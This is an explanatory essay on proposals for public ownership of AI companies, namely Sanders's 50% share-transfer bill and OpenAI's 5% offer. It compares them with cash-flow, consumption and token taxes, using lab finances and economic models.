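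But a doctor buys her textbooks or borrows them from a library that bought them. The labs copied huge amounts of text that its owners had published for people to read, often without asking whether they could use it to build a competing product. A doctor's training also doesn't usually put the textbook's author out of work. A translator whose published translations helped train the system that replaced her therefore has a stronger complaint than the textbook's author would.

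Even so, the argument does not establish how much the public should own. The models could not exist without human writing, but they also need chips, electricity and engineers. If every necessary contributor could claim half, the claims would add up to far more than the whole company. Some share between zero and 100% might be fair, but there is no particular reason to choose 50%.

The argument also points to the wrong group of owners. People in India, Britain and Brazil wrote some of the training data, and Canadian public money supported early work on neural networks, but the bill would pay only people in America. The bill also covers companies such as chipmakers and robot makers, whose products depend much less on what people post online. The case for the bill seems more convincing when it rests on what AI may do to people's jobs and on who should control AI, neither of which requires tracing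 where the data came from.

### The government's stake in Intel

The US government already owns part of a large technology company, the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it bought a 9.9% stake, made up of 433 million new shares priced at $20.47 each, about 17% below the market price. It paid the $8.9 billion with money it had already promised or awarded to Intel, mostly grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

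The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business.

Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios. If that rise is measured from the price the government paid, its stake would have been worth about $44 billion. That is a paper gain of about $35 billion, or $100 per resident, though no resident has received a check. Without the deal, the public would have paid the same subsidies and received no shares. But chip shares rose widely over that year, so the gain is weak evidence of how well officials choose investments.

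Intel is good evidence that the federal government can own a passive stake in a technology company and make money from it, but it is a weaker precedent for either AI proposal. Intel received billions of dollars for its shares, while OpenAI would give its stock away and Sanders would take stock without payment. Congress had also already approved the chip subsidies. No similar program covers the labs, so Axios expects a deal with them to need an act of Congress.

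Intel's consent is also open to doubt. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive resign, so the company may have agreed because it feared what would happen if it refused. In an earlier case, the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80% of the insurer AIG in 2008 in return for an emergency loan, and a shareholder sued. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no legal power to demand the stake, but a higher court threw out the claim because the shareholder had no right to bring it.

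### Is the offer an attempt to buy favor?

OpenAI made its offer while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. Others called it a publicity stunt. If the government owned part of OpenAI, delaying a profitable model would cost the government money too.

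A stake could also give one company an advantage over its rivals. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing network, told Axios that it would amount to a government stamp of approval for one lab. Customers might see OpenAI as safer to depend on, and officials might hesitate to let it fail.

OpenAI can partly answer the concern that a public stake would influence the officials who review its models. Altman proposed public ownership in 2021, long before the company needed their approval. OpenAI also wants other labs to give similar stakes, and if every lab gave the same percentage, none would gain an advantage over the others. The government could send the shares straight to household accounts, so that these officials never controlled them.

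These changes would remove much of the problem, but they all depend on other people's agreement. For now the offer comes from one company in private talks with officials who have power over its products, so the suspicion is reasonable. An act of Congress that set the same terms for every lab would deserve much more trust, even if the stake were still 5%.

### Would the courts allow a compulsory transfer?

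The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill under the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. But courts do not normally treat taxes as takings, so a lot depends on whether judges accept the transfer as a tax.

Sanders's bill calls the transfer an excise, a tax on an activity. Supporters could cite a 1911 Supreme Court decision that upheld a federal excise on doing business as a corporation. They could add that shareholders keep their existing shares, because the company issues new ones for the transfer.

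Opponents would reply that shareholders lose half their claim on a company whether the government takes half their shares or the company doubles the number of shares and the government receives the new ones. They could also cite a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that a federal program required them to set aside for it. A payment in shares looks more like handing over raisins than like paying an ordinary tax bill. But new shares, unlike the raisins, did not belong to anyone before the company issued them.

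The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Income taxes are exempt, but a tax on owning property might not be. If judges decided that S. 4825 taxed a company's value rather than its activity, the tax would probably fail, because there is no sensible way to divide it by population. Even a state with no AI companies would owe a share. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on certain foreign profits, but avoided deciding how far Congress may tax wealth that owners have not turned into income.

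No court has ruled on a tax like this one, and the size of the transfer makes a court test risky. If a court ruled that the tax was a taking, the government might have to pay about $7 trillion to keep the shares, more than it collects in taxes in a year. A smaller cash levy would be easier to defend. OpenAI's gift would avoid most of these legal questions because the company would have agreed to it.

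### Investment and relocation

Investors put money into AI because they hope to keep the gains. An investor who expects $100 to grow to $300 would keep only $150 if the government took half the company, so many risky projects would no longer be worth financing. The bill also creates a cliff, because a robotics company with $199 million in sales owes nothing and one with $201 million owes half its shares.

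The effect on companies that have already paid the tax may be worse. After the transfer, Kestrel has 20 shares and is worth $1,000, half of which belongs to its private owners. It needs $200 for a project that will add $200 to its value. The new investors must receive shares worth $200, and Kestrel must also give the fund as many shares as it sells to them.

| | Before the project | After the project |
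|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $500 | $600 |
| Original private owners | $500 | $400 |
| New investors | $0 | $200 |
| Whole company | $1,000 | $1,200 |

The original owners lose $100 on a project that should have left them no worse off. They break even only if the project is worth $400, twice its cost. If Kestrel paid for it from profits instead, the fund would bear half the cost and this problem would disappear. The rule would therefore do little harm to a company like Nvidia, which has large profits to reinvest, but a great deal of harm to a young lab that depends on selling shares. Anthropic raised about $120 billion by selling shares in November.

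Sanders could fix this without giving up the initial 50%. Congress could require matching shares only when a company issues stock for less than its full value, for example to its staff. When a company sells stock at full value, the fund's percentage falls but its stake keeps its value, so it needs no matching shares.

Critics in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) predict that AI companies would move abroad. The drafters expected this, and under their bill a lab could not avoid the rules by registering an office in Dublin while leaving everyone in San Francisco. If a foreign company bought an American AI company, the US would still treat the buyer as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it. The same would apply if the buyer's managers worked mainly in the US and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there.

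The rule has an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country, and it can't stop people from leaving. Researchers could quit an American lab and start one in London or Toronto, and investors could follow them. A foreign court might also refuse to make a local company issue shares to the US Treasury. Moving would still be expensive for an established lab, since its data centers, suppliers and many of its customers are in the US. I think the existing companies are unlikely to leave suddenly, but the next generation of labs could well start elsewhere.

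Supporters of the bill might accept some of this, because slower investment could give governments more time to respond if AI threatens jobs and public safety. But they can't count on both slower growth and a rapidly rising dividend.

### Public support and the position in December 2026

Taking half appears to be popular. Schena cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. The figure needs some caution because the article does not name the pollster or reproduce the full question, and answers can change a lot with the wording. People might be less enthusiastic if told that the transfer would halve the value of the AI shares in their retirement accounts.

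Despite the bill's popularity, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no action on it since the Senate sent it to committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, but also reported support within the industry for some way of sharing AI's profits with the public.

OpenAI's offer has not produced a public agreement either. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Basu says the accord sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also lists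 internal monitoring. Neither account mentions shares, dividends or a public fund.

S. 4825 will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, Sanders would have to reintroduce it. OpenAI can give away 5% of its shares at any time, although the government may need a new law before it can accept them.

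## The case for taxing the returns instead of owning the companies

A government can collect part of a company's profits by taxing them, without owning shares. The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21%. It applies to every company, including future AI labs, and Congress can change the rate without negotiating with shareholders. On this view, a fund full of AI shares would add risk and political trouble when the government could collect the money through taxes instead.

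Corporate income taxes have so far collected little from the AI labs. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but federal tax breaks saved them $75 billion in 2025. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, and that revenue would shrink if AI replaced workers.

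### What to tax if wages shrink

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax if that happens. A plain-language version, *The future of tax policy* (2026), discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council and that the company had no say in the analysis.

Beyond some point, raising taxes on wages brings in less money because people work less. Suppose 1% more take-home pay makes people work 0.5% more. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a wage tax can then raise at most 46% of national income when workers earn 60% of it. The maximum drops to 33% if workers' share falls to 40%, and to under 10% if their share falls to 10%.

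Their main replacement is a tax on consumption, such as the value-added tax that most rich countries already have. At a rate of 25%, someone with $125 can buy $100 of goods, whether the money came from wages or an inheritance. If they first invest the $125 at 10%, it grows to $137.50 and buys $110 of goods, so the tax doesn't reduce their return on saving. A 20% tax on investment income would cut that return to 8%. Raising all current US tax revenue from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%. Korinek and Lockwood's model returns the money as equal payments to everyone, which makes the system progressive.

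They advise against taxing the normal return on capital, the minimum investors require to invest, unless evasion or other practical problems limit the consumption tax. They would tax economic rents heavily.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which AI eventually does the cognitive work, chips and robots become the scarce input, and the owners of those machines receive nearly all income. They argue that only policies aimed at capital can then reduce inequality for long. They favor either giving everyone capital or paying everyone an income funded by taxes on capital.

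The two papers differ most over rich people who spend little of what they earn. An owner who earns $10 billion, spends $100 million including tax and reinvests the rest would pay $20 million under a 25% consumption tax, or 0.2% of the year's income. Korinek and Lockwood can answer that the owner or the owner's heirs will pay when they spend the money. But displaced workers may need help decades before that, and the owner can use the fortune to gain political influence long before spending it on consumption.

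Korinek and Lockwood do accept taxes on capital in an extreme future where AI systems absorb most of what the economy produces and people consume only a small part. In their simplest model of that future, the best tax on AI capital is about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, wonders why AI systems beyond human control would let anyone tax them. If people are still in control, Weinzierl sees capital taxes as less radical than the theory implies, since most countries already have them. They may also make a very unequal economy seem more legitimate.

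### Taxes on tokens and computing power

Representative Greg Casar has proposed an excise tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Labs often charge by the token. The tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax only on consumers, where it works like a sales tax. If a factory also paid it, the tax would raise the price of everything the factory made, and companies further down the supply chain might pay it again. They oppose taxing chips and data centers for now, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

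Supporters of token taxes also see a practical problem with taxing computing power. If engineers make a model twice as efficient, a tax on computing operations falls by half even though the model replaces as much work as before. *Position* (2026) points out that a token tax would stay the same, but concedes that computing power may be easier to audit.

But if Congress taxed tokens, the companies paying the tax would control the unit being taxed, because each lab defines its own tokens. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) warn in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that the same question can produce different token counts in ChatGPT and Claude, and that a company can change how it counts.

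A token tax is also a poor way to tax profits, because it takes a larger share of a struggling lab's profit than of a very profitable one's. Suppose the tax is $1 per million tokens and labs can't raise their prices. A lab that sells a million tokens for $20 at a cost of $5 would lose about 7% of its profit. A rival that sells them for $5 at a cost of $4.50 would go from a small profit to a loss. The tax could still raise money for displaced workers.

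Some economists would skip special AI taxes. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* recommends moving towards consumption taxes whatever happens with AI. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* criticizes politicians for choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for.

### A tax that works like a stake

A cash-flow tax is the closest match to owning shares if the aim is to share in AI profits. Each year the company pays a percentage of the difference between the money its business takes in and the money it spends. It deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it is made, but it can't deduct interest on loans. If the company spends more than it takes in, the government refunds the same percentage of the shortfall.

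Kestrel, the invented company from earlier, spends $100 on a data center this year. Next year the project brings in either $180 or $40, with equal probability, and then ends. The government can tax Kestrel's cash flow at 20%, or it can pay 20% of the cost in return for a 20% non-voting stake.

| | This year | Next year, if it succeeds | Next year, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's cash flow | −$100 | +$180 | +$40 |
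| Government, with a 20% tax | −$20 | +$36 | +$8 |
| Government, with a 20% stake bought at cost | −$20 | +$36 | +$8 |
| Private owners, in either case | −$80 | +$144 | +$32 |

The government pays $20 this year whether it gives a refund or buys shares. At any tax rate *t*, it pays *tI* towards an investment *I* and receives *tR* from the later receipts *R*. Economists therefore describe a government with a cash-flow tax as a silent partner in every business.

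The project brings in $110 on average, a return of 10%. Suppose investors require a 10% return. The private owners put in $80 and get back $88 on average, which is still 10%, so neither the tax nor the stake discourages them from investing. The government also earns 10% on its $20, which only compensates it for waiting and for the risk. It does better only if Kestrel earns a rent. If average receipts were $150, the government would get back $30, which is $8 more than the $22 it would get from a normal return.

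### What the government pays for its fifth

The match depends on the government paying its share of the original cost. Suppose Kestrel has just spent the $100 when news arrives that the project will certainly succeed. Kestrel is now worth $163.64, which would grow to $180 in a year at 10%.

| How the government gets its 20% | Pays this year | Receives next year | Gain after 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
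| Cash-flow tax already in force | $20.00 | $36 | $14 |
| Stake bought at cost | $20.00 | $36 | $14 |
| Stake bought at the market price after the news | $32.73 | $36 | $0 |
| Donated stake | $0 | $36 | $36 |
| New tax, with no deduction for past spending | $0 | $36 | $36 |

A government that buys a stake at the market price gains nothing extra, which is the problem for sovereign wealth funds that buy late. It gains the most from a donated stake or a new tax. The tax does as well as the donation because the government takes a fifth of what the data center earns without having helped to build it. Shareholders lose the same amount under the tax as under the donation.

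Korinek and Lockwood explain why a surprise levy on existing wealth might tempt a government: it can't discourage investments that people have already made. But investors may see it as expropriation and expect another one. If Kestrel's owners thought they would have to give up a fifth of every new project for nothing, they would put in $100 and get back $88 on average, so they wouldn't build. Any compulsory transfer of shares raises the same worry, including the 50% transfer in Senator Sanders's bill. A voluntary gift such as OpenAI's 5% is less alarming, as long as investors believe it really is voluntary.

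### Losses and foreign profits

The US doesn't normally refund a company's losses. The company carries them forward and deducts them from later profits, if it has any. Under a 20% tax of this kind, Kestrel would owe $16 on its $80 profit if the project succeeded and get nothing back if it lost $60. Its owners would put in $100 and receive either $164 or $40, an average of $102. With a return of 2%, they would probably abandon the project, though it would still be worthwhile if the government bought a stake at cost instead.

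A company with other profits can deduct the failed project's losses from them, so the rule does less harm to Alphabet than to a young lab. Refunds would remove this difference but would be hard to defend to voters. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, according to a report that Bearer-Friend and Polcz quote in *Sharing the Algorithm*. Under a 20% cash-flow tax with refunds, the Treasury might have sent it about $1 billion.

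American law already includes part of a cash-flow tax. Since 2025, companies have been permanently allowed to deduct the full cost of equipment when they buy it. But they can also deduct interest, which turns the tax into a subsidy for some borrowers. Suppose Kestrel borrows $100 at 10% to buy equipment that brings in $110 a year later, and has other profits to deduct the cost from. At a 20% tax rate, it saves $20 in tax this year and pays $20 next year, after deducting $10 of interest. The government has in effect lent it $20 interest-free for a year. Wamhoff and colleagues suggest ending the immediate deduction for equipment and sharply limiting the deduction for interest. A true cash-flow tax would keep the equipment deduction and abolish the one for interest.

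Shares have a clearer advantage when companies book profits abroad. If Kestrel earns $100 and books $60 of it in a tax haven, a 20% tax on the domestic part collects $8. A 20% stake in the parent company is a claim on 20% of the total after-tax profit, wherever Kestrel books it. Wamhoff and colleagues would tax offshore profits that foreign governments tax too lightly, which would narrow the gap if Congress passed the tax and companies couldn't avoid it.

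Countries without a frontier lab can't fully tax the companies that earn most of the profit from AI. They can tax what their residents spend on AI, as some European countries already do with digital services. Their own consumers will bear some of that tax, while a stake in a foreign lab would bring in money from abroad.

### Value before profits

Supporters of public stakes reply that a tax on profits may come too late, because a lab like Anthropic can be worth more than $1 trillion and still owe no corporate income tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz therefore propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. This tax would also apply to tax-exempt organizations and wouldn't depend on where a company booked its profits.

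There are precedents for paying in something other than cash. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* recounts that in 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a 23% stake in Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to people whose images it had used.

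A stake is also harder to avoid than a tax, since a company can't easily pay dividends to its other shareholders while leaving out the public. But executives could still take more of the gains through their own pay or issue cheap shares to staff, and a public fund without votes could do little to stop them.

The government could avoid this delay by taxing shareholders on their gains instead of waiting for the company to make a profit. At present they owe income tax on a gain only when they sell, and if they hold the shares until they die, nobody ever pays it. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would tax very wealthy people's gains on listed shares every year. Someone who bought $1 billion of Anthropic stock at the $83 offer price had a paper gain of about $458 million by 3 December. A 20% tax would collect $92 million of that, even if Anthropic never made a profit. Both this kind of tax and a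 compulsory transfer of shares would face constitutional challenges.

A public fund must also wait for dividends or sell shares to get cash, whereas a government can borrow against future taxes.

### Concentrated risk and political interference

A tax on all corporate profits doesn't require anyone to predict which AI companies will succeed. If the gains go to chipmakers, to banks that use AI well or to a lab founded in 2030, the government collects from them. A fund that held shares only in today's labs would miss those gains. Even a broad index fund leaves out most private companies.

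Korinek and Lockwood still want public stakes alongside taxes, as insurance against the loss of wage tax revenue. But a cash-flow tax offers the same insurance, so this argument doesn't settle whether stakes or taxes are better.

A government with a 20% cash-flow tax loses as much from a lab's delayed product as one with a 20% stake, so the conflict of interest in both owning and regulating a lab can't be only about money. But the taxing government also collects 20% from the lab's competitors, so it has no financial reason to favor one lab over another. Officials who hold shares in a single lab do have such a reason, and they may also care about its share price, which everyone can see falling on the day they announce a new safety rule.

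Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that public ownership raises concerns about corruption, but argue that small stakes across the whole industry are safer than large investments in a few companies. Taxes raise a similar concern, because a company that can't persuade the government to buy its shares can still lobby for a deduction. The $75 billion in tax breaks suggests that such lobbying works.

### Repealing a tax and selling a stake

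A later government can undo either a tax or a public stake, but more people would notice the loss of a stake. When Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, the government gave up two fifths of its claim on taxable profits, and shareholders paid nothing for it. The equivalent for a government that owned 35% of every company would have been giving 14 percentage points to the other shareholders.

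Taxes on rents can be repealed especially quickly because the few rich companies that pay them have a strong incentive to oppose them. Australia introduced a tax on unusually large profits from iron ore and coal in July 2012, and a new government repealed it in 2014.

A government that sells a stake at least gets paid. The US sold its last shares in General Motors in December 2013, about four years after rescuing the company. It recovered most of what it had put in, though it lost more than $10 billion overall. But politicians may sell when the price is low, or spend the proceeds at once and leave nothing for later generations. A fund with a strict spending rule makes spending the proceeds at once harder, though a legislature can change the rule.

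Taxes are easier to increase than ownership stakes. Congress could wait to see how large AI profits become and then raise the rate, whereas a government with a 5% stake would have to buy or seize more shares. But waiting would give the companies time to grow richer and spend more on defeating the tax.

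## How large the returns will be and whether AI companies will keep them

A tax on all corporate profits collects money wherever the gains from AI end up, while a fund that holds shares in Anthropic and OpenAI collects only what those two companies manage to keep. At $121.04 a share on 3 December, Anthropic's existing shares were worth $1.58 trillion, or about $2.2 trillion if all staff awards and convertible notes became shares. Without further growth, the company would have to earn about $158 billion a year to give buyers a 10% return even on the lower figure. Buyers are therefore counting on profits about fifteen times as large as in the third quarter of 2026, when operating profit ran at about $10 billion a year even before deducting staff share awards and charitable donations.

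Investors disagree widely about what AI companies' profits are worth. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported a first trade at $111.50. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day, then rose by more than a third within two weeks.

### Where the gains could go

Suppose a law firm spends $100 to have a person review a contract, and AI can do the same work with $20 of computing. Who gets the $80 saving depends on what is scarce, because the owner of the scarce thing can raise its price until the law firm saves only enough to make switching worthwhile, say $10.

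| What is scarce | Lab | Chip and cloud suppliers | Landowners and power companies | Law firm | Its clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models as good as this lab's | $70 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Chips | $0 | $70 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Sites with enough electricity | $0 | $0 | $70 | $10 | $0 |
| Law firms | $0 | $0 | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $80 |

Shares in the labs pay off only in the case shown in the table's top row. A stock market fund would also collect from chipmakers and from listed companies that use AI well, but it would miss most of the returns that go to landowners. Altman's 2021 plan for an American Equity Fund would have captured some of those returns by taxing land as well as companies.

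No fund can own the gains in the bottom row, because customers receive them as lower prices. Most people would then benefit without any new institution. But someone who has lost a job to AI may have little money to spend at those lower prices.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that a lab can keep some of the gains. The table uses figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*; 吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*; and Fortune (2026). The first-quarter operating result is the nine-month total minus the second- and third-quarter results.

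| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. This suggests that many customers don't consider all models interchangeable, since they would presumably have bought the cheapest if they did. Its loss looks worse than it was because it includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to computing bought on short contracts, which costs much more than its long-term deals. If that is right, its margins should recover as cheaper capacity arrives.

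So far, costs have grown at least as fast as sales. Computing and infrastructure took about 55% of revenue in the first half of the year and 58% in the third quarter. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the cost of staff share awards, fell from 19% to 15%.

吕 reports that Anthropic has spending commitments of about $895 billion, of which about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. To keep computing costs at 57% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $185 billion a year, 2.7 times its third-quarter rate. It would reach that level in less than nine months if revenue kept growing at the third quarter's pace. If growth stopped, its yearly computing bill would exceed its revenue. Anthropic could avoid some of this spending, because about $214 billion of the total commitments either depends on conditions such as partners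 finding finance or can be cancelled before the deals take effect.

OpenAI publishes much less. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) later mentioned a report that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users, though its finance chief said the company was meeting its objectives. In November 吕 relayed market reports that OpenAI had cut the valuation it wanted in its next round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, which is still 47% above the March valuation.

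Revenue comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI can be misleading. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the lab can record either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost or just $80 of revenue, and its profit is the same. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic uses the larger revenue figure for some cloud sales and OpenAI uses the smaller one for some of its own.

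### Falling prices and short leads

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. It would have risen by about $6 billion without price cuts and contractual discounts, so lower prices took away about a tenth of the growth. That pressure is noticeable but not yet a price war, and it may get worse. Yicai, a Chinese newspaper, reported that OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic published its prospectus.

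Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what AI companies can charge. The best of them trail the leading closed models by months. A business customer quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) already considered some of them just as good and cheaper.

A short lead can still be profitable if the lab earns enough before rivals catch up. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion to train a model and then earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. The lab makes $6 billion if its lead lasts eight months, but loses $2 billion if the lead lasts only four, and must then pay to train the next model.

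Labs could protect their returns by making it hard for customers to leave, for example by building their models into customers' software and daily work. The evidence on this is mixed. Axios cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April. That was a success for Anthropic, but it also suggests that businesses can switch labs quickly and that a future rival could win them from Anthropic.

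Suppliers have done better than the labs so far. Nvidia earned about $141 billion before tax in the year to January 2026, more than four times Anthropic's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026. But some of the suppliers' income comes from the labs' investors, not from people who use AI. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion in November, and the banks' extra shares and the private sale added about $38 billion. The company will spend much of this money on computing. If the labs never become very profitable, investors will stop funding them and the suppliers will lose orders too.

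### What innovators kept in the past

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to customers.

Nordhaus could not value every invention separately, so he compared productivity growth with prices and profits. When companies learn to make more with the same labor and equipment, their costs fall. Customers get whatever part of the saving is passed on in lower prices, and companies keep the rest as extra profit. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of a cost saving at first, and that competition then takes away about a fifth of their remaining share each year.

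If an invention saves $100 a year forever, its inventor might get $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and so on. If we discount later years at 9%, the inventor's payments are worth about $26 today and the full savings about $1,211, so the inventor gets 2.2% of the invention's value.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the returns. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* suggests that investors in the dot-com boom may have overpaid because they expected companies to keep a much larger share.

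If AI raised world output by 10%, or about $12 trillion a year, 2.2% of that would be $264 billion. Labs, chipmakers and cloud companies would have to share it. Anthropic alone needs about $158 billion a year to justify its price, and Nvidia already earns almost as much. Nearly all of Anthropic's $158 billion would be economic rent, since investors have put in far less than $1.58 trillion.

Still, an average over half a century of American business may be a poor guide to AI. It includes many improvements that nobody could own, such as a better way to arrange a warehouse. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and Microsoft and Google have kept high margins on software and search for decades. Nordhaus's estimate is a good reason to doubt that the labs will keep most of the gains, but they could keep ten times the historical share and still leave customers more than three quarters.

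### How productive AI would have to become

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) asks how good AI would have to be before a government could use AI profits to fund a transfer of 11% of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult.

In Nayebi's model, machines do a fixed 42% of all tasks and people do the rest. AI makes the machines more productive at the tasks they already do, which raises their owners' share of national income. The required improvement, γ, is

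γ = [*b* ÷ (Θ × (1 − *c*) × *r*)]^σ

The symbols and their US values are:

- *b* is the transfer as a share of GDP, 0.11.
- Θ is the share of AI profits that the public captures through taxes or ownership, 0.145, based on the effective federal corporate tax rate.
- *c* is the share of AI income that goes on running and compliance costs, 0.60.
- *r* is the share of national income that the machines' owners receive before AI improves anything. Nayebi's figures for automation, saving, depreciation and productivity imply about 0.14.
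- σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, 0.66.

Dividing 0.11 by 0.145 × 0.40 × 0.14 gives about 13.5, and 13.5 to the power of 0.66 is 5.6, so machines would have to become 5.6 times as productive at their tasks. That number falls as the public's share rises, as the table shows. The 50% and 100% rows and the last column apply Nayebi's formula to cases the paper does not list.

| Public's share of AI profits | Required productivity | Share of national income the owners would need |
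|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (US today) | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 20.6% (Sweden's corporate tax rate) | 4.4 times | 133% |
| 29.7% (Japan's rate for large companies) | 3.5 times | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 55% |
| 100% | 1.6 times | 28% |

Nayebi's main conclusion is that raising the public share from 14.5% to 33% lowers the requirement much more than raising it from 33% to full nationalization. On these numbers, a government could get most of the benefit without taking half of each company.

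But the top two rows are impossible, because the last column has owners receiving more than 100% of national income. At today's US rate the government would collect 14.5% of the 40% left after costs, or 5.8% of the owners' income. Even if owners received all national income, that would raise only 5.8% of GDP, about half the cost of the transfer. So no improvement in AI would be enough at today's rate, and the public's share would have to be at least 27.5%. This makes the case for raising the public's share stronger than Nayebi claims. A transfer of 5% of GDP would be possible at today's rate, but only if owners received 86% of national income.

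The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 60% goes on costs, which Nayebi bases on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins. Much of what a lab spends is revenue for its suppliers, and some of that revenue is profit. A tax or fund that covered Nvidia and Amazon as well as the labs would recover part of that profit.

Profit also depends on competition. In a version of the model with equal-sized AI companies, profit makes up a quarter of the price with four companies and a tenth with ten. Fewer competitors leave more profit for the government to share out, though Nayebi stresses that this is not an argument for monopoly. Customers pay for that profit through higher prices, so the government would partly be returning their own money to them.

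The model leaves out one way that profits could disappoint even if AI works very well. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes a "demand bottleneck" in which workers who lose their pay to AI buy less, so companies have less reason to automate the next task, and growth eventually drops below its old trend. In that case, sharing the returns widely might protect them, because people with little money tend to spend a larger share of what they receive.

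### Could the boom end in a crash?

AI companies may also invest too much. One investment manager cited by the Congressional Research Service expects $7.5 trillion of extra AI spending worldwide from 2026 to 2030. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, it would have to bring in about $2 trillion a year after running costs by the end of that period, or about 1.6% of current world output. AI could plausibly create that much value, but investors would get their return only if the companies selling AI kept that value.

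*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) uses companies' capital investment to infer what they expect from AI. The five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expect about twice that in 2026. The paper calculates that a boom large enough to explain this investment would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7.

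*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper from July, gives a less comforting explanation. It models AI as a contest in which a few winners take most of the market. If Kestrel, the invented company from earlier, spends $10 to win $15 of profit that a rival would otherwise have earned, the spending is profitable for Kestrel but adds little for society. The rival has the same incentive, so both spend too much. On cautious assumptions, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times when lower prices attract few extra customers. Heavy spending by sensible companies is therefore weak evidence that the returns will be large.

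The paper compares AI with the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, and finds that larger booms end in worse busts. Debt adds to the danger, because a company that can't repay its loans must sell specialized chips when few others want them. The stakes that AI companies and their suppliers hold in each other also add to it, because one company's failure can spread to the others.

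Railways are a useful comparison because the technology succeeded. By January 1850 British railway shares had fallen 85% on average from their peak, according to The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble*, but passengers and manufacturers kept benefiting from the lines that shareholders had paid for. AI could likewise transform the economy and still be a bad investment at today's prices.

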